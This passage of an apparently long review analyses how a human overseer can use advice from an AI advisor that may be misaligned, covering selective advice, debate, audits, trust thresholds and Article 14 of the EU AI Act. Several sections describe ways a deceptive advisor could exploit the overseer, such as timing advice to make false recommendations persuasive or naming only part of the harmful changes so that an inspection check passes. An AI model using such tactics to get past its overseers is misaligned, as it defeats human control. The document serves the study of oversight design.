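| At random times | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| When it seemed likely to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

People who saw the estimate only when it was likely to help did better than those who always saw it, and about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80 and 0.60. Showing the estimate at random times gave no such advantage, so the benefit depended on when people saw it. The last row is an upper limit because no real advisor could know the outcomes in advance.

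Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the estimate. Without advice, people put the risk at zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and these judgments were more accurate than their average judgment. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it. People who saw the estimates only in selected cases still predicted zero 11 per cent of the time.

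Selective advice led to fewer false alarms but more misses when a participant's estimate above 30 per cent counted as a warning. People who received selective advice missed 51 per cent of the defendants who went on to violate their terms, compared with 42 per cent for those who always saw advice and 36 per cent for those who never did. The false-alarm rate was 23 per cent with selective advice, 38 per cent with constant advice and 53 per cent with none. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the approvals example, the group with no advice had the lowest loss at that cut-off. But an overseer with such stakes would use a lower cut-off, and the published averages don't show which group would then do best.

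Noti and Chen also found what they call a scarcity effect. Among people who saw the estimate at random times, those who saw it less often were more likely to adopt it, although the correlation was modest. This effect helps when the advisor is honest, but a misaligned advisor could withhold advice in ordinary cases and give it only to cause a mistake. The overseer might then be more likely to follow the bad advice.

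### When disagreement takes time

An overseer who hears that the advisor disagrees with her has to stop and reconsider, and this takes time even if she was right. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include that effort in the advisor's objective. The overseer first makes a decision $h$, and the advisor can recommend a different decision $\hat y$. If $y$ is the right decision, $V(y,d)$ is the loss from deciding $d$, $p$ is the chance that she accepts the advice, and $\alpha$ is the cost of dealing with the disagreement, the expected loss from speaking up is

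$$p\,V(y,\hat y)+(1-p)\,V(y,h)+\alpha.$$

If the advisor stays silent, the loss is $V(y,h)$. The advisor should therefore speak only if the expected value of $p\,[V(y,h)-V(y,\hat y)]$ is greater than $\alpha$.

Suppose the overseer is about to approve a software change that the advisor thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. Approving it loses 5 units on average and blocking it loses 0.95, so changing her mind saves about 4 units. If she accepts such advice half the time, speaking up saves about 2 units on average. If she is instead about to block a change with a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, changing her mind saves 0.9 units and speaking up saves 0.45. If each disagreement itself loses 1 unit, the advisor should speak up in the first case and stay silent in the second.

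Wolczynski and colleagues tested this rule on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. They used simulated experts instead of people, with mistakes and willingness to accept advice that followed patterns from earlier research. An advisor trained only for accuracy, which always gave its opinion, caused the greatest losses and could leave an expert worse off even when it was more accurate than the expert. In one heart disease setting, where this advisor was 78 per cent accurate and the expert 83 per cent, the advisor did harm even when disagreements carried no penalty. The advisor that followed the rule improved the result or left it no worse.

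These results show what would happen if real experts behaved like the simulated ones. The method also requires the advisor to learn how likely the overseer is to accept each recommendation, and to prefer advice that is convincing as well as correct. This is dangerous with an untrusted advisor, because the same knowledge would let it predict which false recommendations the overseer would accept.

### Short tips and lasting skill

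An advisor can also say less by giving a general rule instead of a separate instruction for every decision. *Precise or Broad?*, a working paper by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, compared the two in an online game where people drive an electric car along a motorway and decide when to recharge. A precise tip gives a specific charge level, such as 60 per cent, while a broad tip is to charge enough for this stretch of road and the next. Both come from the same optimal plan. Players score 1 if they finish as quickly as that plan allows and 0 in the worst case.

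In the larger of two experiments, with 400 people, those given precise tips scored 0.98 by the last round with advice, and those given broad tips scored 0.92. A third group received a broad tip that also told them to assume the worst traffic. This group also scored 0.92, although an ideal reader could have worked out the exact charge from that tip and the map. A precise tip selects one of about a hundred charge levels, which takes almost 7 bits, while a broad tip mostly selects among three plans, which takes fewer than 2. The map already contained the missing information, but people scored lower because they had to work it out.

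The order reversed after the tips stopped. On a familiar map with different traffic forecasts, people who had received broad tips scored 0.87 and those who had received precise ones scored 0.72. The group told to assume the worst traffic scored 0.76, not significantly better than the precise group's score. On a new and longer map, all three groups scored 0.86. Adding a short explanation to each tip raised the precise group's later scores on the familiar map from 0.75 to 0.87 on average. An earlier experiment with 90 people found a clear benefit from precise tips while people were receiving them, but no significant difference on a longer map afterwards.

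The evidence that broad tips build lasting skill comes from one kind of change in the task, with about 33 people in each group. It still matters to an overseer, because she needs her own judgment most when the advisor is wrong or unavailable. In these experiments, the tips that were easiest to follow sometimes left people less prepared to rely on their own judgment.

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), people managed a virtual kitchen by assigning tasks to workers with different abilities. An algorithm compared the players' past choices with those of a well-trained AI to find a single tip of the form "if this is the situation, do that". It picked the tip expected to improve the players' final result most if they followed it, because correcting the most common difference between the players and the AI might have little effect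 on the result.

In randomized experiments, players who saw this tip did better than those who saw no tip or one chosen by a simpler method. With experience, they also found improvements that the tip didn't mention. A one-sentence tip can therefore help with many decisions, as long as the decisions have enough in common and the person understands the reason for the tip.

### Measuring the information people leave unused

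When advice fails to raise people's average scores in an experiment, the scores don't show whether the advice was useless or people ignored something useful. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Ziyang Guo, Jessica Hullman and co-authors, 2025) proposes a measure that separates the two. It measures how much better an ideal decision-maker who already sees the decisions people made could do by also seeing another piece of information.

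Let $D$ be the person's decisions, $S$ the further information, and $R(X)$ the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve knowing only $X$. In terms of losses, the value of what she left unused is

$$R(D)-R(D,S).$$

If the overseer's decisions already reflect everything useful in $S$, the value is zero. If the value is large after she has seen the advice, she has failed to use something in the advice. Researchers can also apply the measure to information she was not shown, to find out whether it would be worth showing.

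Suppose the overseer blocks all 1,000 changes, so her decisions contain no information about which are harmful. As in the earlier blind-spot example, the advisor approves all 100 configuration-file changes, 12 of which are harmful, and labels the other 900 changes correctly.

| Information added to her decisions | Lowest possible loss | Value left unused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | – |
| The advisor's labels | 980 | 0 |
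| Whether the change is to a configuration file | 888 | 92 |
| Both | 88 | 892 |

The labels alone are worth nothing to her, because following them would lose 1,200 units and she is right to keep blocking everything. The file type alone is worth a little, because approving everything except configuration files loses slightly less than blocking everything. Together they are worth 892 units, because she can then follow the labels except on configuration files. An experiment that showed people only the labels could wrongly conclude that this advisor was useless.

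The value of the information is what an ideal reader would gain from it. The driving game shows that people can gain much less, even when everything they need is in front of them. To estimate the value, researchers also need records of past cases with known outcomes, and they need more cases when the information is more detailed. The estimate describes how the advisor behaved in those cases. If the advisor later begins to pass harmful changes to other files, an overseer who relies on the 892 units will approve them.

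## What each measure implies for the design of oversight

In the approvals example, blocking all 1,000 changes loses 980 units, and the overseer has time for 50 inspections. The table shows what happens if a designer bases oversight on each measure alone.

| Measure | What the designer must know | Result | What the overseer does | Failure left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of correct advice | How many changes are harmful, and that the advisor never errs | 138 bits, no loss | Decodes the message and obeys it | A single false bit |
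| Consistency and robustness | The loss from a safe default, and how much more she can bear | 4 unchecked approvals; loss of 976 if the labels are right, 1,380 at worst | Approves four changes labelled safe and blocks the rest | Good advice goes to waste |
| Alignment probability | A lower bound on that probability | Worth following above 0.67; at 0.9, expected loss of at most 298 | Follows every label or none | An overestimate of the probability; a hostile advisor can cost her 2,980 |
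| Debate query complexity | That one of two advisors is always right | 11 bits, one of them an inspection; no loss | Inspects one disputed change | Errors that both advisors make |
| Messages to agreement | That both sides are calibrated | Up to about 100 one-bit messages per change | Exchanges recommendations until the two sides nearly agree | Shared mistakes, and false reports that are still calibrated |
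| Regret | The outcome of every decision, and the largest possible loss | At most 1,862 units more than the better of "follow" and "block" | Shifts her trust towards the better record | A rare disaster after a good record |

These results can't be ranked against each other because they assume different knowledge about the advisor. The 138-bit figure applies only if the advisor is never wrong, while the limit of four approvals holds for any advisor.

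### The design that follows from each measure

A designer who counts correct bits will look for short messages about the fact that decides the case. The overseer can gain a lot from far fewer than 138 bits. Suppose the designer divides the changes into 40 batches of 25, and the advisor sends one bit per batch to say whether everything in it is safe. The 20 harmful changes can affect at most 20 batches, so the overseer can approve at least 500 changes. These 40 simple bits roughly halve her loss, to at most 480 units. In theory, between 20 and 27 bits would do almost as well, but she would have to look up the right entry in a list of up to 134 million ways to block 510 changes.

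Giving the overseer more acceptable options also reduces the number of bits she needs. Mikkelsen analyses a guessing problem in which only one of $q$ possible answers is wrong each time, and finds that it gets easier as $q$ grows. If each of 1,000 changes can run on any of four servers and would damage exactly one of them, about $1{,}000\log\tfrac43$, or 415, bits are enough to avoid all the damage. With two servers she would need 1,000 bits, and with ten about 152. In the earlier example of a second opinion, a third option also lowered the alignment probability she needed, so both measures favour giving her more options than approving and blocking.

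Guarantees that hold when predictions are wrong imply a design with a safe default and a degree of trust set in advance. The designer sets that trust by choosing $\lambda$ in ski rental and the number of unchecked approvals here. Zhao and colleagues warn that merely having a fallback or a monitor guarantees nothing. Someone has to prove what it achieves, and it can act only on signals that arrive while the action is still reversible. They recommend reporting how often a safeguard intervenes, along with the results, the violations and the overhead of running it.

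The trust region implies a cap on how far any report can move a decision. Dworczak and Smolin advise decision-makers to write down beforehand how they will act on the system's outputs. Such a rule can cut extreme recommendations back to the edge of the trusted range, or send them to a slower review with further tests, a second reader or explicit sign-off. Dworczak and Smolin mention a chest X-ray system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared to prioritize patients but not to make clinical decisions on its own. For the software changes, the firm could let the advisor clear routine edits but require a person to approve anything that touches customer records, however confident the advisor is.

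Debate narrows a disagreement to one step that the overseer can check. If one of two advisors is always right, the overseer only has to read the ten-bit number that identifies a disputed change and then inspect that change. Because she reads none of the advisors' arguments, they have little chance to persuade her.

An exchange of estimates suits someone with their own evidence, such as a doctor who has examined the patient. It is of little use to this overseer while she has none, because she would simply adopt the advisor's first estimate. The designer should have her record her own estimate before she sees the advisor's, since the experiments suggest that people find it hard to set aside an answer they have already seen. The designer could also limit the exchange to changes whose estimated chance of harm is near 1 per cent, where a small revision can alter the decision.

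The learning measure calls for audits with recorded outcomes. The audits have to include some of the changes the overseer blocked, or her record will make the advisor look less useful than it is.

### Competing uses of 50 inspections

These designs all draw on the same limited number of inspections. To estimate how often the advisor errs, the overseer should inspect changes at random. To settle a dispute, she has to inspect the disputed change. To guard against a known weakness, she should inspect where that weakness is.

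The overseer's choice of which changes to inspect makes a large difference with the advisor that calls all 12 harmful changes to configuration files safe. If she inspects 50 random changes from those it calls safe, she has about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If she inspects 50 of the 100 configuration files instead, she is almost certain to find one. But focusing on those files works only if she already suspects them and the advisor can't move its errors elsewhere.

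She can do much better if she knows that exactly 20 changes are harmful and can wait for all the labels before deciding. The advisor names 20 changes, and she inspects those. If all of them are harmful, the other 980 must be good, so she approves them and loses nothing. This takes only 20 inspections and doesn't require her to trust the advisor. If any of the named changes is good, she ignores the rest of the advice, uses her remaining 30 inspections on other changes, and blocks everything she hasn't inspected. She then loses at most 950 units, which is less than she would lose by blocking everything.

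Inspecting changes that the advisor calls safe would help far less. Even if the labels were right, 50 inspections would let her approve only those 50 changes with certainty, and she would lose 930 units. If she inspected at random with no advisor, she would lose about 931 on average.

This method depends on the exact count. If 2 per cent is only an average rate and harmful changes occur independently, about 15 per cent of sets of 1,000 changes will contain 25 or more harmful ones. An advisor that names 20 out of 25 would pass the check, and she would lose 500 units from the other five.

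The same example shows how a short message can leave out what the overseer needs to check it. Naming 20 changes takes 200 bits in a simple code, compared with 40 bits for the batches. But the overseer can check each named change with one inspection, while confirming that a batch is safe always takes 25. Her 50 inspections would cover two safe batches. The longer message is better for an overseer who can check it, and the shorter one for an overseer who trusts the advisor and has little time to read.

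Protecting against false advice also gives up some of the benefit of good advice. The loss is severe under the cap of four unchecked approvals, but much smaller if the overseer knows where errors are likely. Blocking all the configuration files gives up 88 units to avoid a possible loss of 1,200, so it is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of the blind spot is above about 7 per cent.

A cautious default can also prevent an overseer from learning. She needs 299 outcomes for a 95 per cent chance of noticing an error rate of 1 per cent. If she makes only four unchecked approvals per 1,000 changes and learns nothing about the changes she blocks, collecting those outcomes would take about 75,000 changes. With 50 random inspections per 1,000 changes, it would take about 6,000, but she would have no inspections left for disputed or flagged changes.

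### Combining designs

It is tempting to use several of these designs in sequence, for example an automatic filter followed by a human reviewer. Zhao and colleagues show why good guarantees for each stage don't ensure a good result overall. Consider $m$ stages in which each stage's output determines the problem that the next one faces. Let $r_m$ be the competitive ratio of the last stage, and let $d_i$ be the largest factor by which stage $i$ can raise the best achievable cost for the stage after it. If the overall cost is the cost at the last stage, then

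$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le r_m\,d_1d_2\cdots d_{m-1}\,\mathrm{OPT},$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the best achievable cost at the start. The guarantee for the last stage has to hold for every problem that the earlier stages might pass on. The factors $d_i$ don't follow from the stages' own consistency and robustness, so the designer has to work them out separately.

To apply this to the approvals, we count costs as Berg and colleagues do, so that blocking a harmful change also costs 1 unit and perfect decisions cost 20. If a filter approves the 12 harmful changes to configuration files without review and sends everything else to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the total is still 1,208 units: 1,200 for the damage from the 12 approvals and 8 for blocking the other eight harmful changes. For this input, $d_1$ is at least 60, and improving the reviewer's work cannot lower it.

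The order of the stages matters for the same reason. If the filter can only block changes or refer them to a person, the firm may lose some good changes, but it keeps the chance to stop every harmful one. If the filter can also approve changes, the firm loses that chance for any harmful change the filter approves by mistake.

### Features of the task that decide between designs

Recorded outcomes are essential for learning from a track record and testing calibration, but they hardly change how many correct bits the overseer needs. Boyar and colleagues distinguish a decider who learns the truth after each decision from one who doesn't. *Advice Complexity of the Online Induced Subgraph Problem* (2015) cites their result for a decider who gains 1 unit for each safe approval and may never approve a harmful change, and gives the same formula for the required bits in both cases, up to a term of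 order $\log n$. In the worst case, earlier changes reveal nothing about the next. Outcomes help only if something carries over from one case to the next, such as the kind of file that causes trouble or the advisor's own habits.

Whether the firm can reverse errors affects both the best default and the trust that the advisor needs. For a choice between two actions and an advisor that knows which changes are harmful when it is aligned, Dworczak and Smolin's threshold equals

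$$1-\frac{\text{loss from the better default}}{\text{loss if every label is wrong}}.$$

The table applies this formula to the approvals, with different losses for a harmful change.

| Loss per harmful approval | Better default | Loss from that default | Loss if every label is wrong | Alignment probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Approve everything | 100 | 1,080 | 0.91 |
| 50 | Block everything | 980 | 1,980 | 0.51 |
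| 100 | Block everything | 980 | 2,980 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | Block everything | 980 | 20,980 | 0.95 |

If the firm can undo a harmful change for 5 units, it should approve everything unless it has a very trustworthy advisor. The threshold is 0.91 because this default is already so good that even perfect advice could save only 100 units. In the last row, the threshold is high because wrong labels would be ruinous. A designer who looks only at the threshold would treat these two situations alike, although the first needs a simple default and the second needs much stronger checks.

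When errors are irreversible, learning from outcomes comes too late, so the overseer needs protection before she acts, such as an inspection, a cap or a default.

A checkable answer matters more than any other feature, because a check can remove the need to estimate trust. The designer should therefore look for a checkable answer before choosing a level of trust. This may mean asking the advisor for a different kind of answer, such as a list of all the harmful changes instead of a verdict on each one. It may also mean recording facts that make a check decisive, such as an exact count.

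If nobody can easily check the answer, but outcomes become known and the firm can survive its errors, learning with random audits is the natural choice. If outcomes stay hidden or errors are irreversible, a good default limits the damage, and the designer can allow as much unchecked advice as the firm could tolerate being wrong. The hardest tasks have none of these features, so the decision rests mainly on the alignment probability, which the overseer may have little evidence to estimate. In those tasks, an extra option, such as delaying the decision or getting a second opinion, could help her more than a more precise estimate.

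### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but without setting an amount of information. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

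- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. For AI systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

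The abilities listed in Article 14 correspond to parts of the designs above. The power to override or stop the system gives the overseer a fallback, and noticing unexpected behaviour is one purpose of an audit. But the article doesn't state how good the fallback must be, how many outputs somebody must check or what error rate the checks must be able to detect.

An overseer of the 1,000 changes could plausibly have every ability on the list and still lose 2,000 units to a deceptive advisor. She may know that the advisor sometimes errs, understand its labels and be free to override any of them, yet have no way to tell which labels are false. Awareness of over-reliance may not help much, since the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong and still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

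Article 14's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It doesn't specify what information those people need to see. Two checkers who each miss a tenth of false matches will both miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but they may miss the same tenth if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

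Commission guidelines or technical standards could still specify a detection rate or a minimum number of checks. The 2026 regulation provides for guidelines on how to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and cites the slow preparation of technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

### Published research from Google DeepMind

Some laboratory research puts numbers on AI-assisted review. The 2025 study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a confidence cut-off of 62 per cent to divide work between people and the AI, but didn't determine the least information a rater needs. The warning about deferential raters in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety also concerns the form of assistance more than its amount.

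Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to stating how much information an overseer needs. They conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. They leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few, and how the number would change if the judge also had to consult human values.

A firm couldn't use either figure as the amount of information its reviewers need. The 62 per cent cut-off came from one set of factual sentences and one AI rater, so the firm would have to find its own cut-off using cases with known answers. Before using the 20 queries, it would have to break the question of whether a software change is harmful into steps a reviewer can reliably judge.
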